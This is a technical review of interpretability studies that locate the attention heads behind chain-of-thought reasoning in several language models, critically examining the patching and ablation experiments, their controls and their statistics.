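Dutta and colleagues tested the heads for each type of subtask on all ten subtasks. The induction heads (in their sense) worked well on all ten, and this group needed fewer active heads than the other two. They also tried using only the heads that belonged to a single type, and concluded that the model does not clearly separate the three types. Their explanation is that inferring "Max is a tumpus" already involves the other two skills, since the model has to connect Max to lempus and lempus to tumpus, choose which word to retrieve, and then copy it. Backup heads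 may also make the types harder to separate.

Groups this large would be expected to overlap by chance. Two random sets of 458 heads, the average number kept in the table, would share about 205. Dutta and colleagues do not compare the observed overlap with chance. The induction heads' success on all ten subtasks is better evidence of a shared mechanism, but a random set of the same size might also have done fairly well.

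### Several routes to the same answer

To find out which heads supply the answer, Dutta and colleagues took each head's output at the last position and converted it into logits with the model's final matrix. If the right word had the highest logit, they counted the head as an answer-writing head. Llama-2 splits invented names into pieces, so the head writes the first piece, such as "j" for "jompus". Most subtasks had several such heads, and some heads served more than one subtask. For example, subtasks 5 and 9 shared some of their strongest answer-writing heads.

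They then traced the answer backwards. For each answer-writing head, they found the position it attended to most, decoded the residual stream there, and looked for earlier heads that had written that content. They repeated this until they reached the first layer or the first token of the prompt. In one example, Stella is an impus, and impuses are jompuses. When the model has to complete "Stella is" with "impus", seven heads write the answer and eight collect it from the question. When it later has to infer that Stella is a jompus, three heads write the answer, four collect it from the question, and another four collect it from the sentence about impuses that the model has just written.

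In subtasks 0 to 3 of the ten, heads take the answer from the question because it is not yet in the generated text. They also do this in subtasks 6 and 7. In subtasks 4, 5, 8 and 9, some heads take it from the model's own steps, and more do so in subtask 5 than in the decision before it. Other heads take it from the six solved examples, where the same invented name may appear in an unrelated role, so the word is right only by coincidence. Fewer heads use the examples this way as the chain gets longer. At each step, average attention also rises at the corresponding step in the examples, which probably helps the model follow the format.

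Dutta and colleagues take these routes as evidence that models use their written steps, at least for some subtasks. This is plausible, but the tracing only follows attention and decoded content. They left all the routes active because removing one might have activated backup heads, so they can't say how much each route contributes, or whether the model would still reach the answer if it could not attend to its own steps. They also conclude that the routes implement different algorithms, but heads could use the same mechanism to copy from the question and from the generated text.

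Parallel routes are a practical problem for anyone hoping to monitor or edit reasoning through a few heads. Dutta and colleagues point out that an intervention meant to change how a model reasons has to account for all of the routes.

### A change of function near layer 16

All the answer-writing heads were in layer 16 or later, about halfway through the network. Two other measurements also changed near this point.

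To test whether the model had connected related categories, Dutta and colleagues trained a probe on the residual-stream vectors of pairs of words. The probe classified each pair as linked positively, linked negatively or not linked in the prompt. They used different invented names for training and testing. Accuracy rose through the early layers, peaked between layers 10 and 15, and then declined. Worked examples in the prompt made little difference to the peak. A linear probe failed, so they used a four-layer network. A probe this powerful may work out some of the relations itself, and related words also tend to be close together in the text, which could make them easier to tell from unrelated ones.

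Dutta and colleagues also measured whether each head's output agreed with the prompt. For example, a head active at "lempus" counts as agreeing if its decoded output is a word that follows "lempus" somewhere in the prompt. Heads agreed with the prompt much more often after layer 16, whatever the subtask. Dutta and colleagues interpret the change as a shift from word associations learned in pretraining to those in the prompt. They describe a "functional rift" in which the first half of the network moves information between related words and the second half uses it to write answers.

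Two of the three measurements decode head outputs with the model's final matrix, which the model normally applies to the residual stream after the last layer. Early heads might carry the same information in a form that this matrix can't decode, which would make the change look sharper than it is. Two other papers support the broad order of gathering information before answering. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that, in four models, heads that retrieve truth values peak in the middle to late layers, after heads that split up and transmit the input. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026), discussed two sections below, found that heads that read facts are in earlier layers than heads that choose premises in all five of its models.

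The exact location of answer-writing depends on the task, even within Llama-2 7B. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied addition problems in which every sum in the examples is one too large. The ten heads that carry the most information about a task were in layers 9 to 16, consistent with the division at the midpoint. However, the heads that apply the "add one" rule were all in layers 29 to 31. Answer-writing starts at layer 16 on PrOntoQA, but on other tasks it may use only a small part of the second half.

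Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that they studied one specific kind of problem with a restricted template, and that free-form reasoning may involve additional mechanisms. They used six worked examples throughout to keep the steps in a fixed form, and they expect CoT without examples to be more complex. They also did not analyse the MLP blocks. Invented categories reduce the need for stored facts, but they note that models also memorise many associations about the structure of language, which are likely to matter a great deal in reasoning about the real world.

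## Qwen2.5-0.5B on word problems: moving chain-of-thought signals into a direct answer

Dutta and colleagues removed heads and checked which reasoning steps the model could still perform. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (Dura, Öztürk and Tekir, 2026) instead copied head outputs from a CoT run into a direct-answer run to find heads that restore the effect of CoT. The experiment used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a half-billion-parameter model with 336 heads (24 layers of 14), and 32 problems from SVAMP, a collection of short arithmetic word problems. Copying one head's output at a time had little effect, but copying about twelve together had a larger one.

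### Sequential patching

Both prompts began with one solved example that used the same operation as the target problem. In the CoT prompt, the example included a worked solution and ended with "The answer is" and a number. In the direct-answer prompt, that phrase came straight after the example's question. Both runs reached the same three words before the answer, so the experimenter had a matching position in each. Besides the written steps, the runs also differed in their example questions and number format. The direct-answer examples gave answers as decimals, such as 7.0, while the worked examples used whole numbers.

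One of the problems asks how many tiles of 4 square feet will cover a floor that measures 2 feet by 12. In its CoT, the model works out that 2 × 12 = 24 and 24 / 4 = 6. Dura and colleagues recorded the output of every head at every token of this text. They then patched these outputs into the direct-answer run one at a time, always at the position where the model is about to write the answer, and measured the change each one made. A CoT of 40 tokens requires 13,440 patched runs, which would take about 20 minutes on one graphics card at the speed they report.

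The results for individual tokens were noisy, so Dura and colleagues grouped the tokens by part of speech, with separate groups for numbers, punctuation marks and several kinds of noun and verb. They averaged each head's effect within a group and kept the three best heads per group. If a head qualified in several groups, they kept it only in the one where it did best. They then inserted the outputs of all the selected heads in a single run. In the published procedure, they don't specify which token's output they used when a group contained several.

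Dura and colleagues kept three heads per group and did not try other values. The number of heads in a set therefore depends on how many parts of speech the CoT contains, so a set of twelve is not an estimate of how many heads the model needs.

### Measuring the shift towards chain-of-thought

Both of their metrics look only at the first token of the answer. Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) compares the model's probabilities for every possible next token in the patched run, $P$, with those in the CoT run, $Q$. It measures how far each is from their average, $R$:

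$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, R) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, R), \qquad R = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$$

The divergence is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical and about 0.693 when they don't overlap at all. A low value means that the patched model resembles the model after CoT, whether or not CoT led to the right answer. CoT led to the right answer in 21 of the 32 problems. In the other 11, a patch that lowers the divergence may move the model toward a wrong answer.

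The margin recovery ratio (MRR) is about the right answer specifically. The margin $M$ is the logit of the correct token minus the highest logit of any other token, so it is positive when the model would answer correctly. The ratio is the share of the gap between the direct-answer run and the CoT run that the patch closes:

$$\mathrm{MRR} = \frac{M_{\text{patch}} - M_{\text{direct}}}{M_{\text{CoT}} - M_{\text{direct}}}$$

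The answer to the problem about the cafeteria's apples is 9. Suppose that in the direct-answer run 9 has a logit of 20 and its strongest rival has 22, so the margin is −2. In the CoT run, 9 has 25 and its rival has 21, so the margin is 4. If a patch raises 9 to 21 and lowers the rival to 21.5 in the direct-answer run, the margin becomes −0.5. The patch has closed 1.5 of the gap of 6 between the two runs, so the ratio is 0.25. The model still gives the wrong answer, and would do so until the ratio passed one third.

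A positive ratio can also mean that the patch moved the model further from the right answer. This happens when the model favours the right token less after CoT than when it answers directly.

### Results of joint patching

Dura and colleagues ran two controls alongside the main test. In the cross-question control, they inserted outputs from the CoT of a different, randomly chosen problem. In the random-activation control, they inserted random vectors, ranked the heads by how well these worked, and patched the top-ranked heads jointly. In both controls, they chose heads afresh for each target problem. The averages were as follows.

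| Inserted outputs | JSD from the CoT run | MRR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.387 | 0 |
| From the same problem's CoT | 0.242 | 0.178 |
| From another problem's CoT | 0.259 | 0.096 |
| Random vectors | 0.402 | −0.003 |

The outputs from the same problem moved the model clearly towards CoT, and random vectors did not. In the cafeteria example, though, a ratio of 0.178 would move the margin only from −2 to about −0.9. Dura and colleagues do not report how many answers the patches changed from wrong to right, so their results show that the heads restore part of the CoT model's preferences, but not whether they restore its answers. For each problem, they also used the same metric to choose the heads and to score the joint patch, which favours the chosen set.

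The random control involves a similar selection, so selection alone can't explain the whole difference. The control would be more convincing if the random vectors had been as large as real head outputs, but Dura and colleagues don't say whether they were. Size matters because some random vectors restore right answers. In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) replaced patches that had produced a correct answer with random vectors of equal size, and 20.7 per cent still produced it.

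Head outputs from another problem achieved 88 per cent of the reduction in divergence but only 54 per cent of the margin recovery. Most of what makes the patched run resemble a CoT run therefore seems to be general, while more of what favours the right answer seems to be specific to the problem. Dura and colleagues conclude that the heads carry partly reusable signals that support reasoning. The signals could also be something simpler, such as an indication that some working has finished and a whole number comes next.

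The effect also varies widely between problems, which the averages don't show. In one problem, a Ferris wheel has 18 seats, 10 of them broken, and each seat holds 15 people. The probability of the answer token was 42.9 per cent before patching. It fell to 5.1 per cent after patching in outputs from the problem's own CoT, with heads chosen by JSD, but rose to 56.7 per cent with outputs from the CoT about floor tiles. It seems three heads that each help on their own may do harm when combined with nine others.

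### What the patches might be moving

Dura and colleagues concluded from the weak effect of single heads that the CoT signal is distributed. This is reasonable, but the design makes a strong single-head effect unlikely. If the answer depends on two signals arriving together, inserting either one alone has no effect. The inserted output also comes from a different point in the text. A head's output at the word "room" normally helps predict the next word, and later layers may not be able to use it at the point where the model has to answer.

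Even a strong effect could have more than one explanation. A CoT usually states the result before it reaches "The answer is", so heads active near the end may simply contain the number 6. Patching them into a direct answer would then copy the result without the reasoning. The cross-question control rules this out as the only explanation, since another problem's answer is usually wrong, but it can't measure how much copying occurs within a problem. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026), a study of a vision-language model with 1,152 heads, handled this better. It searched for heads using 200 pairs of inputs, designed so that each kind of information a patch could move would lead to a different answer, including one that only plain copying would produce.

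Experiments on larger models give some evidence against plain copying. Mehrafarin and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B the 1,319 test problems in GSM8K. They moved the whole residual-stream vector of one CoT token, instead of a single head's output, into the last position of a direct-answer run. In Llama, vectors from verbs led to a correct answer 41.8 per cent of the time, compared with 19.2 per cent for the results of calculations and 13.2 per cent for the numbers used in them. Vectors from early in the CoT also worked better than later ones. After a patch from a verb or a name, the models more often went on to write correct reasoning, so the vector may have restarted the reasoning instead of delivering its result. Dura and colleagues could not have detected this, because they measured only the next token.

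In Llama, at least one patch produced the right answer for 99.5 per cent of problems, whereas direct answers were right for 8.7 per cent and CoT for 84.6 per cent. But a CoT of typical length allows about 3,000 attempts per problem, so the 99.5 per cent figure shows only that a helpful vector exists for nearly every problem, not that the model would select it.

A follow-up casts doubt on how much of the signal can be reused across questions. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, sorted each question's CoT vectors by whether patching them in gave the right answer. They combined the averages of the two groups into a direction for that question, and rotated the last vector of the direct-answer prompt to point along it. Over 25 tasks, this raised Llama's mean accuracy from 46 to 85 per cent, but it required knowing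 the right answers in advance to sort the vectors. When they instead used one direction averaged over all the questions in a task, accuracy stayed at 46 per cent. This suggests that what turns a wrong answer into a right one is mostly specific to the question. The cross-question effect in Qwen2.5-0.5B could still be real, since a margin can improve without the answer changing.

### A different set of heads for each problem

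Sequential patching produces 32 sets of heads, one per problem. The sets chosen by JSD from the same problem's CoT, called the main sets below, contain between 7 and 22 heads and average 12.2, or 3.6 per cent of the model's total. Together they include 94 different heads, or 28 per cent of the total. Sets drawn at random would have included about 233, so some heads recur more often than chance would predict. L14H10 appears in 21 of the 32 sets, L22H7 in 16 and L10H6 in 15, but no head appears in all of them. The average of about twelve heads therefore applies to a single problem, and the number involved in word problems generally is several times larger.

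The choice of metric also changes the sets. For the same problem, the sets chosen by JSD and by MRR share 8.8 heads on average. The main set shares 6.6 heads with the set chosen using another problem's CoT, and 2.2 with the set chosen using random vectors. Two sets would share about half a head by chance, so some heads appear influential whatever is inserted into them. They may be responding to disturbance in general rather than to a CoT signal.

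Seventy per cent of the selections in the main sets are in layers 8 to 15, and layer 14 alone accounts for 104 of 389. The method tests only what a head contributes at the position just before the answer, so it is unlikely to select a head that acts at an earlier position, for instance by linking "each tile" to "4 square feet" within the question.

The differences between problems could mean that the model uses different heads for different problems, or that the measurement is unstable. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, found that a component's measured effect varies strongly between inputs, and that small changes to the data can produce very different circuits. This variation can't average out when heads are chosen from one problem at a time. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*,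 found that circuits also change when the prompts are rephrased, which they attribute to different templates activating different circuits. Repeating the selection for one problem with a new solved example, or with the question reworded, would help to separate the two explanations, but Dura and colleagues do not report such a test.

### Removing the heads

To test whether the heads are necessary as well as able to restore correct answers, Dura and colleagues zero-ablated each problem's set in three settings. They did this at every generation step with CoT, during direct answers, and during bare equations such as "28.0 - 15.0 =", which had no solved example. The table converts their percentages into correct answers out of 32.

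| Heads removed | Bare equation | Direct answer | CoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 10 | 21 |
| Same problem, chosen by JSD (main set) | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Same problem, chosen by MRR | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Another problem, chosen by JSD | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Another problem, chosen by MRR | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Random vectors, chosen by JSD | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Random vectors, chosen by MRR | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| Randomly chosen heads | 11 | 5 | 12 |

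Removing the main set left no correct CoT answers, while removing the same number of randomly chosen heads left 12. The random removals also did considerable damage, although they affected fewer than 4% of heads on average. Llama-2 7B tolerated far heavier pruning on PrOntoQA, but that test used mean-ablation and supplied the correct earlier steps. Here, a mistake at one token carries over into everything that follows.

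The random baseline is imperfectly matched to the main sets. Dura and colleagues drew the random heads from the whole network, whereas the main sets are concentrated in the middle layers. They also drew new random heads at every token of the CoT, so an important head may be removed for one token and restored for the next. A fairer comparison would remove the same random heads throughout, drawn from the same layers as the main sets.

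The baseline of 10 in the direct-answer column may also be unreliable. One list of results marks the model's direct answer to a question about 137 sold books and 105 remaining ones as wrong, but an example elsewhere gives that answer as 242, which is correct. At least one other problem has the same discrepancy.

### Which differences 32 problems can support

All the rows cover the same 32 problems, so they can be compared problem by problem. Since removing the main set left nothing correct, every problem that the model solved under another condition is a disagreement in the same direction. If the two removals were really equally harmful, each disagreement would be like a coin toss. The probability that all $n$ of them would fall on the same side by chance is

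$$p = 2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{n}$$

This probability is about 1 in 2,000 for 0 against 12, so the main set matters more for CoT than the random heads do. It is 1 in 8 for 0 against 4, the comparison with heads chosen by inserting random vectors and scoring them with JSD, and that is too high to rule out chance. At the same rates, 48 problems would have brought it below the usual threshold of 1 in 20.

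This second comparison matters more for the claim about CoT. Heads chosen by their response to random vectors have no known connection with reasoning, yet removing them reduced the number of correct answers to 4, a third of the number after removing randomly chosen heads. Most of the extra damage from removing the main set could therefore come from choosing sensitive heads. Dura and colleagues acknowledge that the random-activation procedure tends to pick such heads, and base their argument on the larger drop with the main set. The sets chosen by MRR give a somewhat better contrast, with 2 correct answers against 9. The probability of a gap this large arising by chance is between 1.6 and 6.5 per cent, depending on how many of the 2 problems solved in the first case were also solved in the second.

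The four sets chosen with real CoT outputs left 0, 2, 3 and 2 correct answers, which are too close to distinguish the sets. There is therefore no good evidence that heads chosen from the problem's own CoT are more necessary than heads chosen from another problem's. For direct answers, the main set left 4 correct and the randomly chosen heads left 5, which is too close to indicate a difference. For bare equations, the counts were 3 and 11, which suggests a real effect. The p-value is between 0.008 and 0.057, depending on how many problems were answered correctly in both conditions.

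A score of 0 out of 32 is also compatible with a true accuracy of up to about 11 per cent on problems of this kind.

### How the model fails, and why equations fail too

Dura and colleagues print examples of several kinds of breakdown. On the tile problem, the model without its main set of heads wrote that 2 feet times 12 feet was 24 feet, then repeated this without reaching "The answer is". On a problem about nails and planks, it borrowed from the solved example, in which John shares 24 cookies among 6 friends, and wrote that John had 24 planks to divide among 6 friends. On the Ferris wheel problem, it stayed on topic but calculated that 18 − 10 = 5 and eventually answered 2. With randomly chosen heads removed instead, the model solved the tile and Ferris wheel problems correctly.

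Of these faults, only the last is clearly one of reasoning or arithmetic. The model can confuse the example with the question only when the prompt contains an example. Repetition may mean that the model can no longer work out the next step, or just that it can no longer end its answer. All of these faults count as wrong answers, so the fall from 21 to 0 doesn't measure how much reasoning the heads carry.

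Bare equations test more directly whether the heads are dedicated to CoT, and the results show that the heads are not. Without the main set of heads, the model answered "28.0 - 15.0 =" with 28.0, and 4.0 × 7.0 with 1980 followed by a long string of zeros. The selection method helps explain this. It looks for heads that influence which number the model writes after "The answer is", so it would pick out heads that fetch or help produce numbers, and the model also needs those to complete an equation. A CoT on a word problem is full of equations, so a model that can't complete "24 / 4 =" will fail however well it plans. The same ambiguity between planning and arithmetic affects the heads that other researchers have found in larger models using mathematics problems.

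Dura and colleagues describe the heads as a distributed "reasoning-support sub-circuit" that CoT uses, not a pure reasoning circuit. They think its functions probably include arithmetic, separating the example from the question and finding where the answer goes. The evidence fits this cautious description, although "circuit" may be too strong, because they did not trace how the heads pass information to one another, identify any one head's role, or test whether a set could work without the other heads. They suggest that three heads per part of speech may be too few to capture everything the model uses to calculate, which would explain why the main sets and the random-activation sets do similar damage to equations. It is equally possible that both procedures find heads that any task involving writing numbers depends on. Removing the heads on a task with written steps but no numbers would help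 settle this, but all 32 problems were arithmetic.

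## Logical deduction in five models: three per cent of heads at each decision

Logic problems can require written steps without any arithmetic. Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026) looked for the heads that choose each step in a chain of deductions. Their paper, *Revealing Algorithmic Deductive Circuits for Logical Reasoning* (later retitled *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*), covers Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, phi-4 and Qwen3-30B-A3B, which have about 1,000 to 1,600 heads each. About 30 heads could restore most of a given choice, and removing a similar number destroyed the reasoning. However, the prompts dictated the form of every step, so the heads may be specific to that form.

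### Symbolic-aided prompting

The prompts use the symbolic-aided format that Nguyen and colleagues introduced in 2025. It numbers the rules, keeps a running list of everything known so far, and writes each inference as a function of known premises and a rule. Suppose that A, H and K are true and that there are three rules:

- Rule1: If A then D
- Rule2: If H, K then E
- Rule3: If D then G

The question is whether E is true. A correct trace would be:

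```
KB = {A, H, K}
=> F(KB['A'], Rule1) => 'D'
KB = {A, H, K, D}
=> F(KB['H', 'K'], Rule2) => 'E'
KB = {A, H, K, D, E}
=> Validate(KB, Question='E') = True
```

KB stands for "knowledge base", the list of known premises, and F stands for inferring something new. The prompt contains solved problems in this format, and the model has to continue in the same way. The examples also set the search order to breadth-first, which works through older premises before newer ones, so the second step uses H and K. A depth-first search would follow D to G first.

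On ProofWriter, whose hardest problems need five steps of deduction, this symbolic format raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 44.8 per cent with ordinary CoT to 68.7 per cent, and Qwen3-8B's from 57.8 to 78.7. It did not help on FOLIO, a set of expert-written problems about real-world topics, where ordinary CoT can use outside knowledge, such as the fact that Novak Djokovic is a famous athlete. The symbolic format restricts the model to the rules it was given, so a study of heads under this format examines reasoning from supplied rules.

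### Three uncertain decisions

To find out where the models had difficulty, Nguyen and colleagues generated problems with single letters as premises and 8 to 18 rules and facts. They ran 50 prompts through four of the models and recorded the probability of each correct token in the worked examples. They counted a token as uncertain if its probability was below 0.8. Most uncertain tokens came from three decisions, which all occur within a single line of the trace:

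- **Choosing a premise.** After the opening bracket, the model has to write a premise that is already known, that some rule can use, and that comes next in the search order.
- **Stopping.** After writing H, the model has to decide whether to close the bracket or add another premise. This decision concerns the current step only, not when to end the whole chain.
- **Choosing a rule.** After the word "Rule", the model has to write the number of a rule that fits the chosen premises.

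The models were usually confident about everything else, including the conclusion of each step. Once the trace contains "Rule1", the model only has to look up that rule and copy D from it. The experiments therefore examine how the model chooses what to infer next and leave out how it draws the conclusion. This focus is sensible because a chain is most likely to go wrong at these choices. Qwen3-8B got about 65 per cent of the inference steps right on these problems, and Llama about 50 per cent.

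Low probability doesn't always mean the logic is hard, though. At the second step of the trace above, applying Rule3 to D would also be valid, and only the search order in the examples favours H and K. Some of the uncertainty about premises may therefore be about search order.

### Pairing clean and corrupted prompts

For each decision, Nguyen and colleagues generated pairs of prompts with the same structure but different correct tokens at that point. The table shows their procedure applied to the first inference in the trace.

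| Decision | Change to the prompt | Clean token | Corrupted token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a premise | The fact A becomes B, both in the problem and in the KB line | A | B |
| Stopping | Rule1 no longer applies to A, and another rule becomes "If A, H then D" | Closing bracket | Comma |
| Choosing a rule | "If A then D" moves from Rule1 to Rule3 | 1 | 3 |

They also made two other kinds of pair. In one, they changed the premise the model had just selected, which changes the rule it needs. In the other, they changed the search order in the worked examples, which changes the premise it should choose next. Both runs in a pair contain written steps, so every position in one run has a counterpart in the other.

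They then restored one head at a time in the corrupted run and measured how much the probability of the clean token rose. The average rise over $n$ pairs is the head's average indirect effect:

$$\mathrm{AIE}(h) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[p_i(\text{corrupted run with } h \text{ restored}) - p_i(\text{corrupted run})\Big]$$

They patched each head at two places. They called it a reading head if restoring its output at the changed words helped, and a decision head if restoring it at the token just before the decision helped. A head can be both.

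Rule choice depended more on single heads than the other decisions did. Restoring the strongest head raised the probability of the right rule number by more than 30 percentage points on average in Llama and by more than 12 in the Qwen models. Single heads had much weaker effects in Qwen2.5-0.5B on word problems, but that experiment moved outputs between different points in two different texts. This experiment returned a head's output to the same point in an almost identical prompt, where later layers could use it.

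The decision heads appeared in a similar order in all the models. Heads that match rule conditions peaked in the middle layers, followed by heads that follow the search order, then heads that choose premises and rules, and finally heads that decide whether to stop. The order within the network therefore differs from the order in the text, where the model chooses its premises before it writes a rule. This makes sense because the model can't choose a useful premise without checking which rules it fits.

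Nguyen and colleagues also traced connections between heads using path patching. They corrupted an earlier head in a clean run, recorded how a later head's output changed, and inserted only that changed output into a second clean run. In Llama, for example, L11H12 and L12H3 influence the condition-matching head L19H12. This influence may be indirect, passing through other heads and MLP blocks in between. Many heads had several roles, so the sets of heads for the three decisions overlap. L11H12 is a reading head for facts, rule conditions and whole rules, and L17H24 takes part in several decisions.

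### How many heads restore a decision

To test sets of heads, Nguyen and colleagues used the logit of the clean token minus the logit of the corrupted token, written $D$ here. They calculated two scores:

$$\text{Sufficiency} = \frac{D_{\text{restored}} - D_{\text{corrupted}}}{D_{\text{clean}} - D_{\text{corrupted}}}, \qquad \text{Necessity} = \frac{D_{\text{disrupted}} - D_{\text{corrupted}}}{D_{\text{clean}} - D_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

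$D_{\text{restored}}$ comes from a corrupted run in which the chosen heads' outputs are replaced by those from the clean run, and $D_{\text{disrupted}}$ comes from a clean run with the reverse replacement.

Suppose the model has to choose between premises A and B. A's logit minus B's is 4 in the clean run and −2 in the corrupted run. If restoring the chosen heads raises the corrupted run's difference to 3, sufficiency is (3 + 2) / (4 + 2), or 0.83, which means that restoring them recovers five sixths of the effect.

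A lower necessity score means that the heads are more necessary. If disrupting the same heads lowers the difference in the clean run from 4 to −1, the score is (−1 + 2) / (4 + 2), or 0.17. Only a sixth of the effect remains without the heads' clean outputs, so the heads are highly necessary.

About 30 of the 1,024 heads restored nearly all of the effect for choosing a premise and choosing a rule. For stopping, the same number restored 60 to 85 per cent. Restoring every head at the decision point would give a sufficiency of exactly 1, because the current token is the same in both prompts and only attention can bring in anything that differs, so the informative result is how much of the effect 3 per cent of the heads restored.

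The three per cent figure applies to one decision. The three sets of 30 heads overlap, so together they contain fewer than 90 heads, or less than about 9 per cent of the total. This count leaves out the reading heads, and the effect of reading was spread over many more heads. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that reading is more distributed and redundant than deciding, but a weak effect from restoring heads doesn't necessarily mean that many heads are involved. When they restore heads at a changed word, the word itself stays corrupted, and later heads can still copy it directly from that position. Even restoring every head there might therefore not bring back the clean answer.

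In this report's terms, the 30 heads are restoring heads, not a self-contained set. *A Implies B* (2024) tested more directly for a self-contained set, using a shorter logic problem in Gemma-2-9B. It let 13 heads work normally and held every other head at its value from a prompt that asked a different question. The 13 heads preserved 94 per cent of the normal logit difference. They formed four groups, and removing any one group from the set reduced the score to 17 per cent or less. This suggests that a small set can be enough even when the other heads' outputs don't depend on the question being asked. But the test covered only the first token of the answer, so the model didn't have to sustain a chain of reasoning.

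The same work found that most of Gemma's MLP blocks, apart from the first, had little effect when patched one at a time. Nguyen and colleagues cite this as a reason to leave MLP blocks out of their search. The blocks still ran in all their experiments, so they could have done much of the matching between premises and rules after attention had brought the two together.

### Removing the heads

The removal tests covered four of the five models, all but Qwen3-30B-A3B. For each decision, Nguyen and colleagues removed the top five reading heads and the top five decision heads, or the top eight of each in phi-4. This was about 1 per cent of a model's heads per decision, and about 3 per cent when they removed the heads for all three decisions together. They removed a head by setting its output to zero (zero-ablation) at every token of the prompt and the answer.

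The figures below are the percentages of correct inference steps on the letter problems, with seven worked examples in the prompt.

| Model | Premise heads removed | Stopping heads removed | Rule heads removed | All three removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.4 | 1.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.3 | 32.6 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.5 | 6.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| phi-4 | 36.3 | 60.5 | 8.4 | 0.0 |

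Removing the rule heads did the most damage in every model. The effect of removing the stopping heads varied much more between models. Without them, Llama got almost nothing right, while phi-4 still got most steps right. Because each removal combined reading heads with decision heads, the figures don't show which of the two the models depend on more.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested the heads on PrOntoQA, the invented-category problems described earlier, and on ProofWriter. The next table shows final-answer accuracy in per cent. The accuracies before removal come from the team's earlier papers on the same format, which don't give exact figures for Qwen3-4B.

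| Model | PrOntoQA before | PrOntoQA after removing all three | Valid format | ProofWriter before | ProofWriter after removing all three | Valid format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 68.7 | 33.3 | 94.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | – | 0.0 | 2.8 | – | 33.3 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.2 | 0.4 | 15.8 | 78.7 | 34.2 | 44.0 |
| phi-4 | 99.4 | 35.0 | 99.8 | 76.3 | 41.0 | 99.7 |

Guessing would score about 50 per cent on PrOntoQA, which has two possible answers, and 33 per cent on ProofWriter, which has three. The heads were identified using problems about single letters, so their effect on sentences about animals and invented categories is good evidence that they are not specific to letter problems.

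The format columns give the share of outputs in which every line follows the template, whatever its content. Nguyen and colleagues use them to argue that the heads carry logic and not just layout. This argument works well for phi-4 but less well for the Qwen models on these benchmarks, where the format often collapsed too, although Qwen3-8B kept it perfectly on the letter problems. Llama's zero on PrOntoQA also needs careful interpretation, because the model had a perfect format score but kept writing correctly formatted lines until it reached the length limit, without giving an answer.

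In one problem, phi-4 is told that Rex is a jompus and asked whether Rex is large. The intact model finds the rules about jompuses and follows them to the right answer. Without the heads, phi-4 cites Rule1 to Rule7 in numerical order, whether or not they apply, apparently because it can no longer find the rule that matches its premise. It still copies each inferred premise into the KB line correctly, so some forms of copying still work.

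However, the same output includes "pmpus" and "lmpus", which are not in the problem. In a ProofWriter example written in ordinary sentences, Nguyen and colleagues observe that phi-4 loses the ability to read the information in the prompt. The heads may therefore be general retrieval heads, which find the passage that matches a given word. Choosing a rule and answering a question about a long document both require this kind of search.

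### Controls for the removal tests

Nguyen and colleagues used MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, to check whether the heads serve only deduction. Removing the heads for one decision lowered MMLU accuracy about as much as removing random heads. Removing all three sets lowered it substantially more than removing the same share of random heads, although they describe the loss as small compared with the collapse on logic. They infer that models also use the deduction heads for general knowledge questions.

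Many MMLU questions depend on facts stored during training, so MMLU is not the most revealing comparison. A more direct check would be to give the model a list of rules and ask it to repeat Rule12 or find the rule that mentions a jompus. If it failed without these heads, they would be necessary for looking things up, which would explain the collapse in deduction.

As a control, Nguyen and colleagues removed 3 per cent of heads at random from the whole network and averaged the results over three draws. Removing the selected heads damaged logical reasoning much more than this did, even when they removed only a third as many. A stricter control would draw the random heads from the same layers as the selected ones, because the reading heads are concentrated in earlier layers.

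Three draws may be too few to show how much damage random removal usually does. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (Mishra, 2026) reports a preliminary test in which removing one randomly chosen head from an early layer reduced accuracy on GSM8K by 45 percentage points. One such head could dominate an average of three draws. Mishra recommends testing 10 to 20 random heads from each band of layers and checking the output format. The near-zero scores on the letter problems are hard to explain as bad luck in the controls, but the smaller differences on MMLU are less certain.

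### The same heads in three prompt formats

The symbolic notation alone might have created the pattern of heads. To test this, Nguyen and colleagues rewrote the same traces in two more natural formats and scored all the heads again. One format replaces the symbolic inference with a sentence such as "Given proven premise(s) ['A'] apply Rule1, we get 'D'." The other says that the premise has been established and that applying the rule gives D.

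The researchers compared the head rankings across formats for ten roles, such as reading facts or choosing a rule, in Llama and Qwen3-8B. In Llama, the symbolic format shared at least three of its top five heads with each of the other formats for all ten roles. In Qwen3-8B, this was true for seven roles. For choosing premises and rules, most of the overlaps stayed between 80 and 100 per cent even among the top 27 heads. Two random sets of 27 heads from a model with 1,024 would share fewer than one head on average, so chance can't explain these overlaps.

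Agreement was weaker for other roles. It fell to between 40 and 70 per cent for most reading roles as the sets grew, and below 50 per cent for reading the search order from the examples. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the search-order rankings are unstable because the effects are small and spread out.

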